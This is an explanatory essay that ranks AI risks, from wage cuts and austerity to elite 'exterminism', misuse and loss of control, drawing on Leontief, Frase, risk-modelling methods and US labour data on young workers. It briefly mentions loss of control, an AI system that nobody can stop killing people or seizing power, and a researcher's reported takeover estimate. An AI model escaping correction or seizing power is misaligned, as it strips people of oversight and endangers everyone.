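# Ranking AI risks: wage cuts, austerity and concentrated control compared with deliberate mass killing by elites

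## The threats being compared, and where the fear of extermination comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require a human mind, such as writing, programming and planning, and it can also control robots. As it spreads, people who work for a living have begun to ask whether the powerful will cut their pay, cut their public support, or kill them if machines do the work.

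Wage cuts and austerity are ordinary political concerns, while mass killing by elites sounds far-fetched. The fears occur together because both assume that employers pay workers, and governments look after citizens, partly because they need what those people do. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine argues that when AI replaces labour, human effort matters less relative to factories and data centres, society has less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power become harder to dislodge. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a person can.)

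The worry had reached electoral politics in the United States by the spring of 2026. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reported that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year feared AI would replace jobs their families depend on. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), unions in California said they had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax but warned that resentment of billionaires and of automation would dominate the next two national elections.

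### The threats, stated one by one

"Elite" here means the small group that owns or controls the most capable AI systems, whether company owners, officials or both. The table also includes two dangers, misuse and loss of control, that have little to do with inequality but could also kill many people.

| Threat | What would happen | Who intends the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower wages | AI does so much of the work that employers hire fewer people or pay them less, and the labour share (the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits) falls. | Nobody |
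| Austerity | Governments cut spending on benefits and services to reduce a deficit or debt, while AI leaves more people in need of them. | Nobody |
| Concentration of control | A shrinking number of people decide how to use AI and the wealth and force it provides. | Nobody, in itself |
| Death by neglect | People die because others withhold food, care or income from them, without a plan to kill. | Nobody |
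| Extermination scenario | An elite freed from its need for workers deliberately kills most other people. | The elite |
| Misuse | A criminal, a terrorist group or a hostile state uses AI to kill large numbers of people, for instance with an engineered disease. | The attacker |
| Loss of control | An AI system that nobody can stop or correct kills people or seizes power. | No human being |

Popular writing tends to confuse extermination with death by neglect. Extermination would be a mass killing, the intentional killing of large numbers of non-combatants by a government or organised group. Somebody has to decide on it, and people or machines have to carry it out. Neglect can kill people without anyone deciding that they should die. The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* imagines about 10,000 people who own all the human-level AI and robots, trade the goods their machines make with one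 another, and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a tax on capital that would pay everyone a basic income. The essay objects that such a scheme depends on the owners' goodwill.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a version that involves even less human intent. In a passage quoted by Joy (2000) in *Why the future doesn't need us*, robot-run industries compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people can no longer afford to live. Moravec thought governments could prevent this through taxation, perhaps for a long while.

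Loss of control also differs because an AI that escaped human command would endanger its owners as well as their former employees. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, sees a meaningful risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months.

Another fear resembles the extermination scenario but involves a different motive. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes people in the AI industry who would welcome digital beings as a successor to the human species. It cites Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who reports meeting many AI workers who think it "would be good to wipe out people". Anyone with that view wants everyone gone, including the rich, even if workers are still useful. In the narrower extermination scenario,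 an elite survives and the others die because they have become useless or dangerous to it.

### Leontief and the horses

The economic half of the idea comes from Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. He wrote about horses and tractors in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article based on testimony to the US Congress. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints a 1982 passage in which he wrote that human labour had always been the "principal factor of production" but might not remain so.

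Leontief's fullest statement of the argument is a chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reproduced on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). The volume came from a symposium where he gave the keynote speech, according to *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* In the chapter, he argues that steam engines replaced muscle power, but people still had to guide the new machinery, so demand for mental work grew and wages rose with it. Computers take over mental work, and Leontief expected the same market forces to now push wages down. He argues that anyone who works by following specific instructions can in principle be replaced, and that people would lose their place in production as horses did in farming.

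Leontief anticipated the reply that displaced workers always find other jobs. He answered that no economic law guarantees this, just as none guaranteed horses other productive work once they were no longer needed in transport and farming. He also anticipated the reply that workers could keep their jobs by accepting lower wages. He wrote that smaller oat rations might have delayed the switch from horses to tractors, but that tractors go on improving, while neither a horse's feed nor a worker's wage can fall very far.

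In *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways and the telegraph were supposedly making them obsolete. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960. They think Leontief missed important differences between horses and people, including that humans are a deeply social species.

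Leontief also noted that horses could not vote, a difference that later retellings often leave out. If they could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, he joked, Congress would have found the money to put 20 million of them out to pasture. For people, who can vote, the chapter describes no killing and proposes mild remedies: shorter hours, longer holidays, earlier retirement, and income from outside the labour market, modelled on social security and Medicare, the US health programme for the old.

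### From useless to exterminated

The idea that elites might deliberately kill large numbers of people entered this debate through the writing of Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber. He killed three people with home-made bombs in a 17-year campaign against modern technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil included a passage of Kaczynski's writing in a 1999 book, where Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across it.

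In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. Either the machines then make all the decisions, with results nobody can guess, or a "tiny elite" keeps control of them and the mass of humanity becomes a useless burden. A ruthless elite might exterminate the masses, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of soft-hearted liberals would keep everyone fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, but at the level of domestic animals. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but found some merit in the reasoning. Joy himself stressed a danger closer to misuse, that new technologies, above all those that can copy themselves, would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.

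The idea got its name from Peter Frase, a writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin. In his essay *Four Futures* (2011), automation has already removed the need for human labour. What follows depends on whether energy and raw materials are abundant or scarce, and on whether people share as equals or an elite controls everyone else's access to resources.

| | Abundance | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | Communism: nobody has to work, and people take what they want. | Socialism: nobody has to work, and democratic planning limits what each person may consume. |
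| **Hierarchy** | Rentism: owners of patents and copyrights charge everyone else for using the machines. | Exterminism: the rich live in plenty and, in the end, kill the poor. |

Frase borrowed the word "exterminism" from the historian E. P. Thompson, who had used it for a different threat during the cold war. In Frase's account, capitalists and workers have always been at odds but needed each other, and robots end that need. The rich then face a large, poor population and fear that it will seize what they own. They can buy it off with welfare, though Frase expects its demands to keep rising. They can also retreat behind walls, guards and drones, but the poor may eventually break in. The remaining option is what the essay calls "the genocidal war of the rich against the poor".

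In this scheme, whether automation leads to exterminism depends largely on scarcity. If an unequal society has plenty of energy and materials, Frase predicts rentism, which is unjust but leaves people alive. Owners still want customers to pay them fees, and they may hire servants merely to show their rank. Exterminism requires automation, an entrenched hierarchy, and resources too scarce to give everyone the standard of living of today's rich.

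Frase presents the four futures in his essay as "abstracted ideal types", simplified models that leave out the complications of real history, rather than as predictions. He adds that scarcity and inequality are both matters of degree, and grants that the last of the four futures may seem worthy of a comic-book villain. He later expanded the essay into a book, *Four Futures* (2016). According to one review of the book, none of its scenarios is a "surefire" forecast.

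Between the essay and the book, the economics writer Noah Smith shifted attention from workers to soldiers. *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (Smith, 2014) considers what happens once armed robots cost less than human infantry. The news site Quartz ran a version as *Drones are about to upheave society in a way we haven't seen*. Smith argues that even Stalin and Mao had to worry about shifts in popular opinion, but the owners of a robot army would not. He was describing what such owners could do to the many, not what they would want to do. In 2017 Ben Tarnoff wrote about the subject in the Guardian.

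By 2025 the idea had spread well beyond the left. Snyder, writing for a Christian readership that expects hard times, asks in *The Elite Already Control Almost All The Wealth* why the rich would need anyone else once AI does nearly all the work, and whether they will come to see the rest of us as "useless eaters", a Nazi phrase for disabled people. This version drops Frase's condition of scarcity, so uselessness alone is supposed to be reason enough for killing. On the American right, Blaze Media's *Your tax dollars are building the robot class* accuses the promoters of the AI boom of hoping that it ends with "the rest of us gone for good". Breaking Fiction's *From term papers to bunkers* describes fringe YouTube channels claiming that global elites plan to sit in luxury bunkers while a catastrophe kills three-quarters of humanity.

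Other popular versions do not involve murder. In *You're not ready for how AI will refactor society*, daveshap coins the phrase "redundant biomass" for most people's standing under full automation, but the darkest outcome in that passage is that owners wall themselves off and ignore everyone else. Under the definitions above, any deaths that followed would be deaths by neglect. The milder phrase "permanent underclass" has become a slogan for the idea that people have two or three years left to get rich before human work loses its value. According to michael-dean-k's *agi-economics*, the economist Gunnar Myrdal coined "underclass" in 1963, and the word already expressed a fear of automation then. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, doubts that wealth would protect anyone, since AI could replace the rich too.

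### What AI can do in late 2026

Leontief and Frase were reasoning about machines that did not exist, but the systems of late 2026 come much closer to what they imagined. A user can give one a goal, and it will plan the steps, write and test software, search for information and correct its own mistakes, often for hours without help. These systems are strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

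They have also begun to speed up the development of AI itself, which is the main reason people now discuss the replacement of most labour as a near prospect. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans, most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites, among other evidence, an assessment by METR, an independent testing organisation that spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic.

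Present AI systems fall well short of replacing all office workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls the idea that a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work "totally wrong", because such models lack basic abilities to learn. Automation of physical work is further behind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to become able during 2027 to control robots in simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. An elite that wanted to live without workers would need robots that could run mines, farms and power stations, which is much harder than folding laundry.

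Forecasts for the whole transition differ widely. Erdil's opponent in that debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an explosive advance to AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, when most people now under fifty would still be of working age.

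## How to rank threats of very different size and likelihood

Ranking a pay cut that has already begun against a massacre that may never happen requires a common measure. The usual one is expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of 10 million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths.

Multiplying a threat's likelihood by its size requires two numbers that are hard to find. In its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. That works when engineers can list most of the ways a machine may fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can do this for AI systems with open-ended uses. It also finds no consensus on best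 practice, and reports that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to compare one catastrophe with another.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed method for turning a scenario into a numerical risk estimate. They designed it for cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and do not claim that it suits slow, diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Ranking wage cuts and austerity as well requires a looser version, which has five steps.

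### Step 1: write each threat as a scenario

Nobody can put a probability on "AI will crush the working class", because no future event would settle whether it had happened. A usable scenario specifies an actor, a chain of causes, a date and a measure of harm.

| | Lower wages | Extermination scenario | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | Employers | An elite that commands AI and robots | A terrorist group |
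| **Chain** | AI does more tasks cheaply, employers hire fewer people, and pay falls. | Robots replace workers and soldiers, an elite controls the robots, and it decides to kill. | The group gets AI's help, makes a pathogen and releases it. |
| **Date** | By 2050 | By 2050 | By 2050 |
| **Measure** | Income lost | Deaths | Deaths |

A ranking should compare the likelihood of every threat over the same period. A danger with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening within thirty years, so a threat looks more likely if it is given a longer period than the others.

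The choice of scenarios can also distort the result. Murray and colleagues sort cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in their example, and then discard the implausible ones. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses nine scenarios, which the researchers chose with four cybersecurity experts. Narrowing the list this way may remove the scenario that matters most. A warning sign is that outsiders keep naming routes to the same harm that are missing from the list.

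### Step 2: estimate the probability

The best starting point is a base rate, meaning how often such an event has happened in comparable past cases. If 3 out of 100 comparable governments did something within a decade, 3% per decade is a reasonable first guess. Even a record with no events is useful. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. The usual mistake is choosing poor comparisons, which can be detected when a slightly different choice gives a very different rate. No set of past cases fits the extermination scenario perfectly, because past rulers all needed workers and soldiers.

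Without a good base rate, one can break the scenario into steps and multiply their probabilities. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Here is the extermination scenario as such a chain:

1. By 2050, AI and robots can do nearly all work and fighting.
2. If so, a small elite controls them.
3. If so, the elite wants most other people dead.
4. If so, it gives the order.
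5. If so, nobody manages to stop the killing.

Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that each step has a 50% chance:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

Someone who gives every step a 50% chance should therefore give the whole scenario about a 3% chance. If they lower the chance that the elite wants to kill to 1%, the chance of the whole scenario falls to 0.06%.

People often find a story more likely as it gains detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this the conjunction fallacy, the mistaken belief that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983, and its average answer was 0.14%. Another group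 estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Its average was 0.47%, even though an invasion was only one of the ways relations could break down.

Adding a motive also makes an event seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank the possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as likelier than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The extermination scenario has a motive too, such as Frase's idea that the rich would fear the poor, so it may seem likelier than the bare statement that somebody kills most of humanity by 2050. A researcher can check for this by asking one group how likely the full story is and another how likely the bare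 outcome is.

Asking for counts instead of percentages makes people less likely to rate a narrower group as larger than the broader group that contains it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. About 65% gave the narrower group the higher figure. When students were asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, 25% did.

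Breaking a threat into steps can also make it look too unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios leads people to favour outcomes that follow one plausible plan over those that can happen in many unlikely ways. The 3% above covers only one route to mass killing. In another, an elite that still needed some workers might use robot soldiers against the losing side in a civil war. Three independent routes at 3% each would give a total of almost 9%.

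A sceptic can also make almost any threat look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. Twenty steps that are each 90% likely have a combined probability of only 12%. Murray and colleagues accept that a detailed chain of steps will miss some real possibilities that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall guess. They leave out any step that could fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers, because including it would count the same obstacle twice. One check is to estimate the probability both as a whole and step by step, and then explain any difference.

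Outside reviewers can catch mistakes as well. Murray and colleagues altered three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. A result from one reviewer is weak evidence, but the test takes little effort.

No reviewer can fully correct a risk estimate for the choices of a human opponent. Unlike a faulty valve, a terrorist may look for the least guarded part of a power station. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for machines fail when an attacker can study the options before choosing. An elite that wants to escape control can likewise plan around whatever safeguards the estimate assumes.

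### Step 3: estimate size, duration and reversibility

The size of a harm depends on how many people it affects, how badly and for how long. If 50 million workers each lose $2,000 a year, they lose $100 billion in one year and $1 trillion over a decade. Reversibility matters because a later government can restore a benefit but cannot bring back the dead. Concentration of control is also hard to reverse, because the people who want to undo it may no longer have the power.

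Comparing lost pay with deaths requires an exchange rate, and any rate is a moral choice. If one death counts as much as $10 million in lost pay, the decade of pay cuts equals 100,000 deaths. At $1 million per death, it equals 1 million deaths. Some of the lost pay goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices, and people disagree about how far those gains make up for the workers' losses. Keeping deaths and income in separate columns for as long as possible is safer, because readers can then apply their own rate.

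When one threat can lead to another, the same harm may be counted twice. Lower wages and austerity can both lead to death by neglect, and concentrated control is a step in the extermination scenario as well as a harm in itself. If the estimates for wages and neglect include the same deaths from poverty, the list overstates the number of deaths. To find such overlaps, one can imagine that a threat has disappeared and ask whether any other estimate should shrink.

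Many organisations skip the multiplication and use a risk matrix, a grid that turns rough ratings of likelihood and severity into a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical grid may correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. Suppose a grid counts any probability under 10% as low, 10% to 50% as medium, and 1,000 to 100,000 deaths as medium severity. It could rate a 20% chance of 2,000 deaths above a 5% chance of 80,000 deaths, even though the second risk has ten times as many expected deaths.

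| Threat | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Rating in the grid | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% (low) | 90,000 (medium) | Lower | 8,100 |
| B | 11% (medium) | 1,100 (medium) | Higher | 121 |

The grid ranks B first, although A has about 67 times the expected harm. Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than random choice, when the likelier risks tend to be the milder ones. AI threats broadly follow that pattern, from wage cuts, which are likelier and milder, to extermination. A grid also has a top category, so an attack that kills 200,000 people may get the same severity rating as the death of everyone. If a tiny change in an estimate moves a threat across a boundary and reorders the list, the order comes from where the grid's boundaries were drawn.

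### Step 4: ask what AI adds and what people can change

Terrorists sought biological weapons before modern AI existed, and governments cut budgets without it. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the risk without AI first, then the extra risk that AI adds. If the yearly chance of a deadly attack is 1% without AI and 1.5% with it, AI accounts for only the extra half a percentage point. Loss of control over AI has no such baseline because it cannot happen without AI. If a harm was growing just as fast before AI came into use, anyone who attributes that growth to AI is probably overstating AI's effect.

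To estimate AI's contribution, Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that measure what a system can do. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, then judge how likely a criminal group with that system would be to complete one step of an attack. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them. This is a form of Delphi study, a method also used for a 2025 expert ranking of AI risks. Forecasts with numbers are easier to check, because experts who predict ten times more damage have to reconsider if the yearly figures stay the same.

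Deciding what to do about a threat also depends on its tractability, meaning how much a given effort would reduce the risk, and on how many people already work on it, since the first researchers on a problem usually find easier improvements than later ones. These factors can reverse the ranking. Suppose $10 million would cut a risk of 1,000 expected deaths by 1%, or a risk of 100 expected deaths by half. The money would save ten lives if spent on the larger risk and fifty if spent on the smaller one.

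People may neglect a problem because it is not real or because nobody can do anything useful about it, so neglect alone does not prove that a problem deserves more attention, though it is often taken as proof. An advocate who cannot name a project worth funding has shown only that the problem is neglected.

### Step 5: vary the inputs

Every estimate should have a range. If each of the five steps in the extermination chain could have a probability anywhere from 20% to 80%, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0.03% to 33%. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence in the range, which helps to reduce overconfidence. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this many times to show how often each result occurs.

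Such a simulation can understate the chance of extreme results if it treats the inputs as independent. Faster progress in AI, for example, could make several steps of the chain more likely at once. Averages can also mislead. If the true probability is equally likely to be 0.03% or 33%, the average is about 16.5%, nearly all of it from the pessimistic case.

Varying the inputs shows which parts of the ranking depend on them. If misuse ranks above wage cuts under every reasonable set of inputs, that result is robust. If it does so only when a death is valued at more than $5 million, the ranking should state that condition. If the order never changes, someone may have chosen the input ranges to protect it.

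### The dispute over tiny probabilities

The case for ranking threats by expected harm is strong. This method treats each person's death as equally bad, however many others die, and treats a 1% risk to each of 100 people as equal to one certain death. Anyone who accepts both ideas will rank a threat that is ten times less likely but kills a hundred times as many people as ten times worse.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims magical powers and promises a vast reward in return. Pascal puts the chance of receiving it at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one such day. The expected gain is about 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in 2007. A story about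 AI might persuade people in the same way if the disaster it describes is large enough to make up for the lack of evidence.

Philosophers call the view that accepts such bets fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any sure benefit and any tiny probability, there is some larger benefit that would be better to have at that probability than the sure one. Wilkinson defends it with the example of a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He admits that choosing the research seems intuitively wrong to him, but argues that intuitions about small chances are unreliable. He cites evidence that jurors convict as readily when fingerprint evidence has a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance is 1 in a million.

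Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why the problem is hard to escape. A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to swap that for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of any extra life.

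Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept one of three unwelcome results:

- **Recklessness:** it is right to give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the benefit, however vast, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

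The same choice arises for harms. Anyone who wants a ranked list has to reject non-transitivity, because it may leave no consistent order.

Several philosophers would accept some timidity. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues against choosing an action that will almost certainly fail over one that guarantees a decent result. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed ignoring probabilities below some threshold, but this lets anyone dismiss a threat by dividing it into a thousand versions, each improbable enough to ignore. Many economists prefer to cap how much any outcome can count. Wilkinson replies that critics of fanaticism end up with rankings that depend on remote events nobody can affect. With a cap, the importance of saving lives today could depend on how many good lives people lived in ancient Egypt.

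Another reply is to keep using expected harm but question the mugger's numbers. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal says that the more money the mugger promises, the less likely the mugger is to pay. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, a bigger promise does not raise the expected payoff. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* includes a different defence of work on unlikely catastrophes, which compares the case for such work to the case for voting, where one ballot rarely decides an election but the stakes are large.

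The ranking of AI threats depends heavily on how small the probabilities are and on whose lives count. Aviation regulators already act on very small chances. Murray and colleagues cite a US rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A 1% chance is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. A one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 8,000 expected deaths, enough to rank above many certain harms. At one in a quadrillion, the expected toll is less than a hundred-thousandth of a death. If only people now alive count, the harm cannot exceed 8 billion deaths. Counting everyone who might be born in the future removes that limit, and a tiny chance of extinction can then outweigh everything else. A careful ranking should show the order both with and without future generations.

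### Official standards and the effective altruism test

The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, gives guidance for organisations of any kind. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An organisation sets its criteria, identifies and analyses its risks, compares them with the criteria, deals with them and reviews the results. Because the objectives belong to the organisation, a company that replaces half its staff with AI may record a success. It considers the lost wages only if workers' interests are among its objectives, or if it expects strikes or lawsuits. A third edition of the standard was at the draft stage in March 2026.

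The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet, and does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. NIST is revising the framework, after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed additional guidance for catastrophic risks.

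Both frameworks help managers handle the risks of their own organisation or AI system. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good with limited money and time, starts from a donor who could work on any problem in the world. Its members compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness, which one can write as a product:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

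The terms stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness is irrelevant to a company's fire safety plan, because the company must prevent fires however many other firms do the same. It is essential for a donor, because an extra million dollars changes little in a field that already has billions.

The test can mislead when people replace the quantities with scores out of ten. The extermination scenario would get the top score for scale because it would kill so many people, and a high score for neglectedness because few people work on it. Neither score depends on how likely the scenario is. To avoid this, scale has to mean expected harm, which includes probability.

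### Why "already happening" does not mean "most important"

A harm that is already happening has a probability of 100%, but it may still be small. A 1% chance of losing 100,000 lives is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, ten times as large as a certain loss of 100. Present harms often feel more important because they have identifiable victims and researchers can measure them. Better evidence makes the estimate of a harm more reliable, but it doesn't make the harm larger.

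NIST recommends that organisations safely stop developing and using an AI system when its risk is unacceptable, such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. Any one of these is enough, so the recommendation covers catastrophic risks before any catastrophe begins, as well as severe present harms that may never become catastrophic.

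Timing affects what to do first. A worker who loses a job this month needs income this month, even if a larger danger is ten years away. A distant danger can also be urgent if the chance to prevent it will soon pass. Limits on who commands robot soldiers, for instance, would be far easier to enact before anyone has an army of them.

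## Judging the threat to jobs and wages

Lower wages are the easiest threat on the list to study, because employers record every hire and every payment. Up to late 2026, US records show no wave of AI layoffs, but they do show that young people are finding it harder to get jobs doing work that AI can do. Some studies also find that pay for such work is falling behind pay for other work. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

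### How pay can fall without mass layoffs

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI may take over some while people keep the rest. An accounting firm might have ten junior staff who check invoices, draft letters and talk to clients. If AI handled the invoices and letters, the firm would need only seven juniors, and it could reach that number by not replacing the next three who leave. No layoffs would appear in the statistics, but three graduates who would have started there would have to look elsewhere.

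The seven who stay may lose out too. Other firms also want fewer people like them, so their threats to leave are less convincing and the firm can give smaller raises. The money it saves goes to its owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) gives an older example from car factories, where robots replaced most of the workers who attached parts by hand, so more of the income from each car now goes to shareholders.

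Automation can also raise pay. The economists Autor and Thompson argued in 2025 that the effect depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If AI does the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more skill, so fewer people can do it and they may earn more. Pay may fall if AI does the difficult parts, because more people can then do the job.

Firms are already changing whom they hire and what the jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 by how much of the work AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, the advertised work shifted away from tasks that AI can do. About 52% of the shift came from firms advertising different jobs, and about 39% came from firms changing the tasks within similar jobs, which a simple count of lost jobs would miss.

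### Fewer first jobs for young workers

The most detailed evidence on US hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI can do or already does.

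Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so the researchers see no sign of economy-wide job losses. Other indicators are consistent with this. In September 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 for a second week, and that job postings on Indeed had risen above the previous year's level for the first time in almost four years.

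Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is now about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The gap also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to see whether people in each occupation mostly hand tasks over to it or mostly use it for help. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mostly use AI for help. One possible reason for the gap is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which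 is most of what a new graduate knows, and worse at what they learn from experience.

The researchers stress that they have not shown that AI caused this pattern. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. When the researchers allow for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18% to 9%. This adjustment may also remove some of AI's real effect, because AI may harm graduates by replacing what they learned at college.

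The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI rose sharply during the pandemic, relative to other occupations, and was falling well before ChatGPT appeared. It has dropped by about 30 percentage points since its peak in mid-2020. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic rise, but the other 17 took employment below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

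The most serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13% in ADP's records but 2% in the American Community Survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. ADP's records overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that the mismatch arises mostly in education, health care and public administration. Part of it comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

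The evidence for other explanations is mixed. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work. But Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI.

Government records also show a decline. In a study for the US Census Bureau, Tucker (2026) found that employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries fell 12.4%, and attributed up to a quarter of the fall to monetary policy. These records cover far more employers than ADP's, so the decline is not limited to ADP's clients.

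However, young workers have suffered similar declines before. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies today's exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and the years after them. It compares young workers in exposed industries with those in other industries, then subtracts the same difference for older workers.

| Period | Young workers in exposed industries | Older workers in exposed industries | Relative decline for the young |
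|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −10% | −7% | 15% |
| 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | −23% | −7% | 18% |
| 2022 to the end of 2025 | −13% | +2% | 16% |

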